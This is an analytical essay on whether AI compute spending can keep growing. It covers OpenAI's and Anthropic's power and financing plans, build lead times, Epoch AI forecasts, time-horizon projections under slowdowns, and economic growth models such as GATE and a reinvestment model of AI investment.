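OpenAI seems to expect slower growth after 2027. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI told investors in April 2026 it was planning for 30 GW by 2030. You reports an internal forecast of low double-digit gigawatts in 2027. If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027, reaching 30 GW three years later would require power to grow 36 percent a year. With chips becoming 40 percent more efficient each year, its compute would grow 1.9-fold a year. Quadrupling compute every year from 12 GW, with the same efficiency gains, would take about 280 GW by the end of 2030, more than half of average American electricity use.

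OpenAI's budget also suggests slower growth. Quartz (2026) reports that the company plans to spend about $600 billion on chips and data centres through the end of the decade. If that includes the $50 billion for 2026, spending would grow only about 45 percent a year. OpenAI may well raise the figure, because its income is growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue tripled to more than $40 billion in the year to August.

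Anthropic disclosed its commitments when it applied to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also wants to set up its own data centres. An amended filing in November listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations running until 2045, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

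Anthropic would pay about $103 billion over those twelve months if its spending kept quadrupling from an annual rate of $40 billion. Existing contracts cover roughly two-thirds of that. The filing projects payments of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $120 billion a year after the first twelve months. Anthropic has been signing more contracts and can sign others, but the ones it has now fall far short of what fourfold growth would require beyond 2027.

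Lenders have committed money well before the revenue arrives. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion that investors have since lent for the plan, including $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. As at Hyperion, a separate company borrows the money, and it leases the chips to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which gains when more of these systems are sold, guarantees most of the repayment on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent. The guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the holders of the unguaranteed debt are also the last to be repaid.

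Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the largest developers. That still looks right for 2027, since much of the money has been committed. It is less certain for later years, because AI shares fell after the analysis and Broadcom's guarantee, like Meta's for Hyperion, is least reliable in a slump.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow even if investors had the money to continue. Nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, so Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for a smaller increase and wait for the resulting products to earn money before deciding on the next. Each increase also takes longer to build than the last, because it needs things that a developer cannot simply rent or buy.

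| What the developer needs | Size of investment | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

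Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They estimate that OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but they expect lengthening lead times to delay that until around 2035.

The delay is so long because each 2.2-fold increase takes longer than the one before. In a simplified calculation, the difference is about four months, since a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of the way to a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale. If the first step takes a year, the next four take 16, 20, 24 and 28 months. OpenAI would then have about $770 billion of compute near the end of 2033, instead of in 2030, and would reach $1 trillion about a year later.

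Edelman and Ho acknowledge that the effect might be only half as strong, because permitting can begin before the funding arrives and a determined company can build much faster than usual, as xAI did in Memphis. Their argument also applies to a developer's total compute, not to single training runs, so developers could keep increasing their largest runs fivefold a year for another year or two by taking compute away from other work.

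So far, developers have not slowed down in the way predicted. OpenAI's compute budget tripled in 2026 instead of growing 2.2-fold. The largest AI data centres still go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, even though they now cost tens of billions of dollars. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $28 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt, OpenAI was using about $53 billion of equipment by the end of 2025, so the $15 billion starting point was probably too low. The 30 GW it plans for 2030 would contain about $840 billion of equipment, close to the trillion dollars that Edelman and Ho expected only in 2035. In April OpenAI had identified more than 8 GW of that capacity and had prospects for another 14 GW.

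The argument seems wrong to assume that investors wait for one increase to pay off before they fund the next. Anthropic's lenders did not wait, and developers now start several campuses at once. Long lead times need not slow growth if companies order far enough ahead, though they then risk buying more than they need. If AI revenue disappointed, investors would probably become more cautious and start to wait as Edelman and Ho describe.

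Lead times are a better guide to the industry's growth than to one developer's, because a developer such as OpenAI can get around a chip shortage by renting from another company. Once the largest developers use most of the world's chips, they too have to wait for new factories. TSMC can add capacity for an existing chip technology in about fifteen months, somewhat faster than the table's two years, but it says new technology takes more than five years.

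### Whether the trends can last to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. It finds that developers could keep increasing the compute in the largest training runs four- to fivefold a year until 2030, when a run would use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest runs of 2025. Such a run would need about $200 billion worth of chips and roughly 10 GW of power, probably spread over several sites. Developers would also increasingly train models on data generated by other models. The report lists a change in investors' mood, strict regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

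Growth in 2026 has mostly exceeded the report's forecasts. Installed computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, compared with a forecast of 2.3-fold a year. The forecast for developers' revenue was that it would triple each year. OpenAI's did, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May, more than five times its level at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI.

However, the trends are hard to reconcile through 2030. In 2025 the largest training run used about 2.5 percent of the world's AI compute while it was running. If training compute grows faster than total capacity, that share has to rise.

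| Growth of the largest run | Share of world compute in 2030 if capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, % | If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, % |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 40 | 22 |
| 4.5-fold a year | 72 | 39 |
| 5-fold a year | 121 | 66 |

Training compute could possibly keep quadrupling every year until 2030 if world capacity keeps growing as fast as it did in 2026. One developer would have to control a far larger share of the world's compute than any does now, and stop using much of it for customers or experiments during the training run. Fivefold annual growth would leave too little compute for everyone else. A longer run would require a smaller share, but developers avoid very long runs because better chips and algorithms can make them obsolete before they finish.

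### How a slowdown would affect AI's abilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much less capable AI models would be if compute grew more slowly. It measures capability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

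In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute *E*:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive *β* means that improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better, and *λ* measures how much extra experiments help. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. When a developer's compute grows more slowly, its final training runs grow more slowly and its algorithms improve more slowly. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

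The paper estimates that 1 percent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 percent, and takes *λ*/*β* to be about 0.95. Each 1 percent of growth in research compute therefore lengthens the horizon by about 0.9 percent. The table applies this to some of the growth rates above, using continuous growth and assuming research keeps a constant share of a developer's compute.

| Growth of compute | Time for the horizon to double, months |
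|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 7 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 10 |
| 1.9-fold a year, as in OpenAI's plans after 2027 | 15 |
| 1.37-fold a year, if spending grows 5% | 30 |

A slowdown delays distant milestones the most. Suppose it begins when AI can do tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and the doubling time for task length rises from 7 months to 15. Tasks that take a working month are about two doublings away, so AI can do them after about 30 months instead of 14. Tasks that take a working year are between five and six doublings away, so they take about seven years to reach instead of a little over three.

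Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts from September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will complete one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The two projections hardly differ before 2028, so METR's measurements of today's models cannot yet show whether slower compute growth delays progress as predicted.

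The paper tests whether more compute lengthens the time horizon at a steady rate. It compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family use nearly the same algorithms. The relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales across about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattens slightly at the top. Two families are not much evidence, and allowing for the flattening lengthens the delay in reaching one-week tasks from two years to seven.

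The model's most important assumption is that compute alone limits research. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing the research improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. In a version of the model that includes human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown about 60 percent a year, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

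AI labour could make a larger difference, because it can grow much faster than a company's staff. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. That pace cannot last, and a dollar spent on agents is not equal to a dollar of a good researcher's time. But in the version of the model that includes labour, if effective research labour tripled each year while compute grew 1.9-fold, the time horizon would double every 12 months instead of every 15. If research labour grew tenfold a year, the horizon would double about every eight months, almost as fast as before the slowdown.

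These figures assume that extra labour substitutes for scarce experiments equally well no matter how much labour there already is. If researchers already have more ideas than they can test, a tenfold increase in AI labour would help much less. The agents also run on the same chips as the experiments, so a developer whose compute is growing slowly has to choose between them.

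## Growth models in which AI speeds up the economy that pays for it

The calculations so far mostly hold economic growth at about 3 percent a year, or 5 percent in current dollars. If AI raised that rate, the economy could pay for more compute, which might raise growth again. Published estimates of the extra growth from AI range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to more than 20.

### Reinvesting the income from compute

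Suppose compute earns a fraction *R* of its value each year after running costs. The owner reinvests a fraction *s* of that income, and the compute loses a fraction *δ* of its value each year. The stock then grows at the rate

g = s × R − δ

Wachter and Wachter set the depreciation rate *δ* at 25 percent a year and assume that investors require a 15 percent return, so compute has to earn 40 percent of its value a year. An owner who reinvested all of those earnings would expand their stock of compute by 15 percent a year. For the stock to grow 70 percent a year without outside money, compute would have to earn 95 percent of its value a year.

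A high return on capital tends to fall as the capital stock grows. In the standard production function that Wachter and Wachter use, income per dollar of capital drops by 37 percent each time capital doubles, if nothing else changes. The table starts with a return of 80 percent and assumes that the owner reinvests everything.

| Year | Stock of compute | Yearly income, % of stock | Growth over the next year, % |
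|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 55 |
| 1 | 155 | 60 | 35 |
| 2 | 209 | 49 | 24 |
| 3 | 259 | 42 | 17 |
| 5 | 344 | 35 | 10 |
| 10 | 475 | 28 | 3 |

The stock cannot exceed 572, because at that level income only just covers replacement. Investors would stop before then, in the fourth year, when income falls below the 40 percent they require.

Returns decline partly because prices fall. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. An owner's income then holds up only if customers buy 13 times as much or move to better models that cost more. Customers have done enough of both to keep AI companies' revenue growing, but the loop depends on them continuing to do so.

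The loop can also avoid falling returns if compute replaces workers. An extra machine normally earns less than the last one because there are fewer workers per machine. If compute can do the workers' jobs too, the owner can add labor along with machines.

### How GATE works

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a world economy in which AI speeds up the growth that pays for it. In the model, a planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over time.

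The planner's spending on chips adds to a stock of compute that loses 30 percent a year. Research makes new chips better and algorithms more efficient. Buying quickly costs extra. If the planner adds a fraction *x* to the existing stock in a year, each unit costs

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

times the normal price. For ordinary capital the cost of expanding rises quadratically, but for compute Epoch AI considers values of *χ* above 2, which make it rise faster than that. With *a* at 1 and *χ* at 3, for example, adding 10 percent to the stock costs 10 percent more per unit than normal. Adding 100 percent costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding 200 percent costs 4.3 times.

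Those settings look too harsh for recent years. They imply that growing the stock of compute 2.6-fold in a year, as the world recently did, would take additions of 190 percent at about four times the normal price. Compute per dollar has instead kept improving, although it might have improved faster if demand had grown more slowly.

Some of the compute trains models, and larger training runs let AI do a wider range of tasks. Between a lower threshold and full automation, every tenfold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) automates the same additional share of tasks. Nobody knows how much effective compute separates the two points. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson's best guess was that going from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent would take 10,000 times as much. In his model, that increase took about 12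 years with human investment alone, and about 5 years when AI also sped up research and economic growth.

The rest of the compute runs "digital workers", which do the automated tasks. Their effect on output depends on how badly the economy needs the tasks that AI can't yet do. A builder with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs bricklayers. GATE represents this with a parameter *ρ*, which Epoch AI sets at −0.65, and a lower value means that the remaining tasks hold back output more. If AI labour becomes practically unlimited in a fraction *f* of tasks, and displaced workers move to the others, the economy's total labour input multiplies by

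(1 − f)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

| Tasks automated, % | Labour input if workers change tasks | If displaced workers cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 90 | 345 | 35 |

If automating the first 30 percent of tasks took five years, and ordinary capital kept up, output would grow 20 percent a year. Even with a much tighter bottleneck (*ρ* = −2), it would grow 11 percent a year. The scarce tasks make growth much slower than it would be under full automation, but still far above 3 percent. Golub, in *GATE review*, praises the model for including such limits, which technology leaders often leave out.

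Higher output gives the planner more to invest, which raises output again. In the full simulations in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), annual growth can exceed 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Exceeding 30 percent growth, which Open Philanthropy calls "explosive", requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho also ran a version with skeptical investors, AI companies that capture little of the value of their research, and displaced workers who can't change tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

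### The $25 trillion result

The planner in the GATE model would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. That is 25 times Goldman Sachs' estimate of actual AI investment in 2026. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and if AI could eventually do all of their work, reaching that point even one year earlier would be worth an enormous sum.

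Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, and it called an immediate investment of nearly $20 trillion a year unrealistic when it released the model. It attributed the problem partly to an assumption that software can replace people in every task, when many tasks would need robots. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's prediction of 23 percent growth for 2027 extremely unlikely, but they still treat the investment result as some evidence that the world spends too little on AI.

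The gap between investment in the model and actual spending remains partly unexplained. Assuming that companies capture only part of the value of their research barely changed the result. Adding investors who thought AI might never automate more than 30 percent of tasks reduced initial investment to 15 percent of world output. Fear of regulation or taxes, and the cost of automating physical work, might explain some of the rest.

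The size of the chip industry is a simpler reason to distrust the figure. World chip sales were $628 billion in 2024, and new factories take years to build, so an attempt to spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025 would mostly have raised prices. GATE's adjustment costs are supposed to represent this, so they must be far too low for spending on that scale, even if reasonable for smaller increases.

### Inferring productivity from investment

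Wachter and Wachter start from what companies spend and ask how productive AI would have to be to justify it. Their model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. When AI becomes more productive, the amount of capital worth owning rises in the same proportion, and companies invest until they have it.

The five hyperscalers' capital spending was $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the 25 percent of capital that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent a total of $2,452 billion. If *X* is the factor by which productivity rose, they had to replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand it to *X* times its size, and then replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

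2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (X − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × X)

This gives an *X* of about 2.7. The AI sector produced about 3.1 percent of GDP before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 makes GDP about 5 percent larger.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that AI has a 50 percent chance of making another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance in 2030. They chose that figure to represent maximum uncertainty and did not estimate it from data. In the table, the gain per year is a compound rate over seven years.

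| Further jumps | Chance, % | Extra GDP by 2030, % | Extra growth, points a year | AI's share of output, % | Yearly AI investment afterwards, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 | 0.8 | 8 | 441 |
| One | 50 | 20 | 2.6 | 19 | 1,186 |
| Two | 25 | 58 | 6.8 | 39 | 3,192 |

In the first row, investment ends up about 60 percent below the $1,090 billion expected for 2027, even though the boom was fully justified. Once companies have the capital they want, they only have to replace it. Chip makers and builders could therefore suffer a slump even after a justified boom.

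### Whether investment is a reliable guide

The method measures what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble. Managers may also be competing for the same customers, in which case their total investment overstates what AI will earn.

The same method, applied to the telecommunications boom of the 1990s, implies that managers expected a productivity gain of about 30 percent. This assumes that equipment lost 10 percent of its value a year and that spending rose steadily from 1995 to 2000. Network technology did improve greatly, but competition forced carriers to pass most of the benefit on to customers, and many of the new carriers went bankrupt.

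Rising prices are another problem, because Wachter and Wachter treat all spending as if it bought real equipment. If a fifth of the total only covered higher prices for memory and other parts, the productivity jump would be 2.2-fold instead of 2.7-fold. The choice of starting point matters less. If half of the 2022 spending was on warehouses and other non-AI assets, and that half stayed constant, the jump would be 4.4-fold, but the sector would be half the size, so the gain in GDP would still be about 5 percent.

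The main model assumes that investors will supply any amount of capital at a 15 percent return. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 makes that doubtful. If investors demanded 20 percent, the model's ideal stock of AI capital would shrink by 16 percent. That would set builders back but would not change the range of growth estimates much.

In the model, wages also adjust smoothly and output outside AI stays constant. In practice, an AI sector producing 39 percent of GDP would have drawn many workers and materials away from other uses. It might also have put people out of work faster than they could find new jobs, and other industries would then produce less.

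The model's treatment of demand matters more than either friction. GDP in the model is the sum of the two sectors' output, so a twentyfold increase in AI services is worth twenty times as much. With two further jumps, AI output rises 19.5-fold and GDP rises 58 percent. If AI services and everything else instead combined the way tasks do in GATE, with the same *ρ* of −0.65, the same increase in AI output would raise GDP by only about 4 percent, because people would soon have all the AI services they could use with the houses, meals and medical care available.

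GATE reaches much higher growth with the same bottleneck because its AI keeps learning new tasks. Whether growth takes off therefore depends mainly on how much more of the economy's work AI learns to do, and having AI produce far more of what it already does would add little.

### The feedback loop in AI research

AI can also speed up the research that improves it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this loop would become strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more researchers or training compute. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

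Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research 9 percent more productive. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 9 percent more effort eventually makes algorithms about 9 percent more efficient. By their estimate, this raises the score by another 0.56 points. That gain leads to a third of about 0.32 points, and the gains keep shrinking, for a total of roughly 2.3 points. If one point made research about 15 percent more productive, each gain would produce another just as large. With a larger productivity boost than that, progress would keep accelerating.

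The 9 percent comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is an increase of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. If it was actually twofold, the increase per point is a little over 4 percent.

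But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If three-quarters of the fourfold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 13 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is below the threshold but strengthening, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They also warn that AI might improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, but more slowly at the work that makes up most of GDP.

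Their model also includes economic loops, in which better AI raises income and the income pays for more compute, but they do not estimate how strong these loops are. Their other figures allow a rough calculation. The research loop returns 0.56 of each point, so the economic loop has to supply the other 0.44. If it worked only through training compute, income would have to rise by nearly 7 percent for each point and triple over 16 points.

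US GDP grew by less than 10% over that time, so the feedback loop through the whole economy is far too weak. The leading developers' revenue at least tripled, though much of that growth probably came from customers catching up with what AI could already do. A loop through one company's revenue can run for a while in a slow-growing economy because the company is taking money and chips from other uses, but the loop weakens when there is little left to take.

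### How fast factories and robots could multiply

Even very capable software would need factories, power plants and robots to raise the output of physical goods. Wachter and Wachter's figures for 2022 give a rough idea of how fast this capital could reproduce itself. The United States had about $65.6 trillion of private capital and produced $25.5 trillion of output, or 39 cents per dollar of capital. About 7 percent of the capital wore out each year.

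Suppose that AI and robots could supply all the extra labour, so that output per dollar of capital stayed the same as the stock grew. This is the reinvestment loop again, with *R* at 39 percent and *δ* at 7 percent. If new capital takes *T* years to build, growth satisfies

g = s × 0.39 / (1+g)^T − 0.07

| Time to build | Growth if the country invests half its output, % a year | If it invests everything, % a year |
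|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 32 |
| 1 year | 11 | 24 |
| 2 years | 9 | 20 |
| 4 years | 8 | 15 |

No economy could invest all of its output, because people have to consume some of it. The growth in the first column is close to the fastest on record. Income per person grew about 9.6 percent a year in Japan from 1945 to 1970 and 8.9 percent a year in South Korea from 1960 to 1990, according to Wachter and Wachter. Both countries could copy methods from abroad, and Japan was also recovering from a war.

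Automated factories could beat these rates by running day and night. If a dollar of capital produced twice as much, a country that invested half its output and took two years to build new capital would grow 20 percent a year. But the robots would add to the capital stock. At $100,000 each, one for every American worker would cost about $16 trillion, a quarter of the existing capital stock. Output per dollar of capital would fall at first unless the robots worked longer hours or did better work than the people they replaced.

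Growth of 10 to 20 percent a year therefore seems physically possible once machines can do nearly all physical work. Growth above 30 percent would also require equipment that is much cheaper or quicker to build than today's. Neither rate could begin until robots were good enough to do that work, and factories that depend on human workers would build the first generations of robots.

### The case for slow growth

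The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. This kind of estimate multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving. If AI affects 5 percent of work and makes it 14 percent cheaper, for instance, productivity rises by 0.7 percent.

Other economists have used similar methods with more optimistic inputs. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 0.29 points from the European Central Bank. These are several times Acemoglu's figure but would still leave growth near 3 percent.

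AI has improved much since 2024, so it may well affect far more than 5 percent of work. Even if it made 40 percent of work half as expensive, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of 20 percent over a decade, or 1.8 percent a year. GATE gives 12 percent a year or more with the same share of tasks, because it allows the supply of AI labour to grow almost without limit and investment to respond. Acemoglu's method suits a tool that makes existing work cheaper, but it would miss most of the effect of AI that could replace workers outright.

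Adoption may be slow even if the technology is ready. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. A hospital that gets an excellent diagnostic model still has to change its procedures, train staff and decide who is responsible for errors.

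Businesses have reported little effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year, which is far below explosive growth. Executives may not notice gains that individual employees make, though, and their forecasts may be as cautious as the superforecasters' were about AI spending.

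National statistics also show no takeoff. US GDP grew by an ordinary 2.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025, and the strong third quarter of 2026 is too short a period to establish a trend. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (August 2026), Epoch AI found that official figures missed some output and understated GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Growth would still be within its normal range after correcting for this.

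Some historical evidence also supports the sceptics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that countries at the technological frontier find it hard to sustain even 3 percent growth. Electricity and computers transformed the economy without raising growth much above its earlier rate. But neither could do a worker's whole job, so their record is weaker evidence about AI that could.

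Measured results fit the slow-growth view better than GATE's early forecasts, while GATE is a better guide to what would happen if AI could do a third or more of all work. An extra one or two percentage points of growth by 2030 seems easier to defend than either extreme. That would require AI to spread much faster than executives expect, but would not depend on robots.

### How much time faster growth would buy

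AI spending that starts at 2.4 percent of GDP and grows 70 percent a year eventually forces the rest of the economy to shrink in current dollars. The table shows how long that takes at different growth rates if all the spending goes to domestic production.

| Extra growth from AI, points a year | Nominal GDP growth, % | AI spending when the rest starts to shrink, % of GDP | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
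| 0 | 5 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 2.6, as with one further jump | 7.6 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 6.8, as with two further jumps | 11.8 | 17 | 4.7 |
| 20, about as in GATE with 30% of tasks automated | 25 | 36 | 8.8 |

Growth fast enough to make the economy 58 percent larger by 2030 would let spending keep rising at this pace for less than two and a half extra years. Sustaining the pace for most of a decade would require growth on GATE's scale.

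Even these figures are generous, because they assume the faster growth begins at once. In Wachter and Wachter's model, most of the gain from two further jumps arrives in 2029 or later. By then, spending that grew 70 percent a year from its 2026 level would have passed 7 percent of GDP. Developers could borrow against the growth they expected, but until it arrived they would have to find the chips, power and electricians in an economy still growing at near its old rate.
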